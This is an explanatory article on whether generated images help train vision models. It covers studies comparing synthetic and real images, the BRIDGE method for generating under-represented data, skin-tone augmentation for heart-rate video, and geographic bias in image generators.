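### Generated images compared with real ones

An image generator can produce pictures of things no camera has recorded. But it learned from real images, and a team might do better to train its vision model on some of those directly.

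In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared training on generated images with training on real ones. They built two training sets for each of five classification tasks. For the first, they wrote captions that named the classes and generated pictures from them with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images. For the second, they searched LAION-2B for real pictures of the same classes. They used CLIP to remove pictures that did not match their labels from both sets, then further trained a version of CLIP on each set.

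Accuracy at recognising types of aircraft rose from 64.9% to 68.7% after extra training on 139,000 generated images, and to 82.7% after extra training on the same number of real ones. Using more generated images did not close the gap. Across all five tasks, real images did at least as well as generated ones, which sometimes lowered accuracy.

This is expected in theory, because images from a generator trained on LAION-2B cannot contain more information about that collection than the collection itself, and they can contain less. Geng and colleagues found that blur and other artefacts explained part of the difference, and wrong details explained another part. A picture of an aircraft with the wrong engines, for example, may look convincing but teach a classifier the wrong features.

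The comparison assumes that a team can search the original images and that those images include what the team needs. Geng and colleagues cite an exception from earlier work, in which a generator trained further on real medical images produced better training data than a search of LAION could find.

They also suggest generating combinations that the original collection lacks. This suits rare combinations, such as a wheelchair user on a rainy night, because a generator that has learned each condition separately might be able to combine them. The study did not test this, and it measured accuracy on whole classes, not on rare cases within them.

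In the night-driving study by George and colleagues, too, real night images lowered miss rates somewhat more than artificial ones.

### BRIDGE

*Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, by Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (November 2026), introduces a method called BRIDGE that decides which images to generate without labels or a list of conditions. It improves an encoder by repeating these steps:

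1. Train the encoder on the current set of images, which starts at about 10,000.
2. Score each image by the average squared distance from its embedding to its 100 nearest neighbours, so that isolated images get high scores.
3. Keep only the images between the 75th and 99th percentiles. In practice, the method then takes the 2,000 just above the 75th percentile and picks 500 that are as different from one another as possible.
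4. Use Stable Diffusion 3 to make five variations of each chosen picture, changing details such as pose, texture or colour. The generator receives the picture but no text.
5. Add the 2,500 new images to the set and continue training.

After four rounds of generation, the set has about 20,000 images.

The method skips the most isolated 1% because many of them are damaged files or badly cropped pictures, and because a generator is more likely to fail on something very unusual. Laitenberger and colleagues express this trade-off as

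expected benefit = ρ × b − (1 − ρ) × λ

where ρ is the probability that a variation is faithful to the original, b is the benefit of a faithful one, and λ is the harm from an unfaithful one. Suppose a faithful variation is worth 1 for a common image, 3 for an uncommon one and 5 for an extremely rare one. If the generator succeeds 95%, 80% and 20% of the time and its failures do no harm, the expected benefits are 0.95, 2.4 and 1.0. The uncommon image is then the best choice. If failures do harm, the extremely rare image becomes an even worse choice.

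Average accuracy on seven classification tests, including tests of aircraft, flowers and pet breeds, was 42.3% with BRIDGE's usual selection, 35.5% with randomly chosen images, and 34.3% with the most isolated images. This supports the decision to skip the extremes.

It does not show that isolated images are worth targeting, though. Accuracy was still 42.2% when the researchers lowered the start of the range to the 50th percentile, and 42.1% when they lowered it to the 1st. All three versions left out the most extreme images and chose a varied set from the rest, which may explain the gain.

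In another test, the researchers added back real images they had withheld from the original set, as many in each round as BRIDGE would have generated. Average accuracy was 41.5% with generated images and 40.7% with restored ones. The difference is too small to show that generated images are better, since accuracy with BRIDGE's usual settings ranges from 41.5% to 42.5% across the paper's comparisons.

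This result is consistent with the one by Geng and colleagues, who favored the real images by searching for them in the generator's own training collection. In the BRIDGE test, the restored images came from the same small source as the rest of the training set, while Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on a much larger one.

It is also unclear how much of BRIDGE's gain comes from filling gaps. In one experiment, the researchers compared two training sets of about the same size, one with equal numbers of images per class and one with very unequal numbers. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 31.2% with the equal set and 31.1% with the unequal set, so the imbalance did almost no harm. Yet adding BRIDGE to the unequal set raised accuracy by 11.1 points. Most of that gain must have come from something other than repairing the imbalance, such as more images or longer training.

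In the main comparisons, BRIDGE's encoder received about 1.5 times as many training updates as the others. When the researchers used a different type of network and gave both versions the same number of updates, gains ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the training method. The starting sets were also small. Adding 10,000 generated images doubles a set of 10,000 but would enlarge a set of a million by only 1%, and the researchers did not test the method at that size.

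The study's most important limitation for coverage gaps is that it reports average scores on other datasets, not accuracy on the rare kinds of image that BRIDGE chose, and does not compare groups of people or places. The average could rise while the performance gap between two subsets of the data stayed the same or grew.

### Changing skin tone in heart-rate video

Two studies of remote heart-rate measurement (rPPG) do report errors by group. Both address the shortage of darker-skinned people in training videos by altering existing recordings. This is harder than altering a photograph because the edit must preserve the tiny colour changes caused by the pulse.

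Ba, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming Difficulty in Obtaining Dark-Skinned Subjects for Remote-PPG by Synthetic Augmentation*, trained a generator to produce frames that looked like the output of an existing program that changes the apparent race of a face. A heart-rate network also had to be able to recover the original pulse from the generator's frames. The existing program's output contained no pulse, so the researchers allowed the generator's frames to differ slightly from it in colour. They trained the generator and the heart-rate network in turns.

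They used recordings of 32 people from UBFC, in which only about 5% of participants have dark skin, and tested the results on 58 other people. The table shows the average error in beats per minute for their network and an older one.

| Network and training videos | Skin types 1–2 | Skin types 3–4 | Skin types 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network, original videos | 3.38 | 4.67 | 6.92 |
| New network, altered videos | 4.36 | 4.52 | 5.61 |
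| New network, both | 2.37 | 2.95 | 4.97 |
| Older network, original videos | 3.31 | 5.86 | 7.19 |
| Older network, altered videos | 3.88 | 4.00 | 6.34 |
| Older network, both | 2.32 | 3.18 | 5.89 |

For both networks, training on altered videos instead of the originals reduced the error for the darkest skin and raised it for the lightest. Both sets of videos had the same people, movements and heart rates, so this is good evidence that the range of skin tones in training matters.

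Training on both sets gave the best results for everyone. With the new network, the difference in error between the lightest and darkest groups fell from 3.54 to 2.60 beats per minute. But the error fell by about 30% for the lightest group and 28% for the darkest, so it remained about twice as high for the darkest. Only 12 people in the test had skin types 5 or 6, so these figures are uncertain.

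*PhysFlow* (Comas, Alomar and colleagues, 2024) changes skin tone without the separate face-altering program. It measures the lightness and hue of the skin in each video, then learns to vary them while keeping the rest of the recording. The training set must include some darker-skinned people, and the lighting within each video must be steady. The researchers trained three networks on a dataset that met both conditions and tested them on MMPD.

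| Network | Skin type 5, before | Skin type 5, after | Skin type 6, before | Skin type 6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysNet | 10.65 | 7.35 | 13.74 | 9.47 |
| EfficientPhys | 11.92 | 7.71 | 16.25 | 10.53 |
| DPMN+TDM | 7.77 | 6.76 | 11.08 | 8.72 |

Before the change, two of the networks had larger errors for type 6 than the fixed formula POS, whose error was 11.17 beats per minute. Afterwards, all three did better than POS, which suggests that a coverage gap had caused part of their error. Their errors were still at least twice the 3.1 to 4.2 beats per minute they had for type 3 before the change. Comas and colleagues do not give results for lighter skin types after the change, so its effect on the performance gap between skin types is unknown.

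Both methods copy the pulse from the original recording. Because darker skin returns a weaker pulse signal in real video, a network trained on altered videos may learn from a clearer pulse than it will receive in use. Neither study compared altered videos with the same number of new recordings of darker-skinned people, which would show how much this matters.

### How a generator passes on its own gaps

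Some conditions are also rare or missing in the images used to train generators, and a generator may fill these gaps with a narrow set of typical scenes. In *GeoDiv*, Basu and colleagues examined 160,000 pictures of ten everyday things in 16 countries, made by four generators from simple prompts such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria". Across the generators, 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those for the United States showed a paved one. In pictures from one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% of houses in Egypt were made of stone and 88% of houses in the United Kingdom were brick.

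If a company wanted its car detector to work in a Nigerian city with mostly paved streets, and generated 1,000 pictures with a prompt like this, about 770 would show unpaved roads. The detector would have few examples of the paved streets where people will use it, even though the gap would look filled in a count of images by country. Attractive pictures can hide the same problem. Images from the generator FLUX.1 tended to look wealthy and well kept, but they varied less.

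The company could ask for paved streets and particular kinds of weather, vehicle and lighting in the prompt. This helps only with conditions that someone has thought to list and that the generator can draw correctly. Starting from real pictures, as BRIDGE does, ties the results more closely to real scenes, but the changed details are still generated. The heart-rate videos that Ba and colleagues altered likewise depend on how well the face-altering program represents darker skin.

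These errors can build up if a method reuses its own output. In BRIDGE, 7–13% of the pictures chosen for variation early on were already generated ones, and the share later rose to 34–45%. The researchers did not filter out the generated pictures.

A team can catch some of these problems by asking people who know the place or condition to check a sample of the pictures before training. It should also keep generated images out of the final test set. If the training and test images both come from a generator that never produces images of paved streets in Nigeria, the detector could get an excellent score without having to find a car on one.
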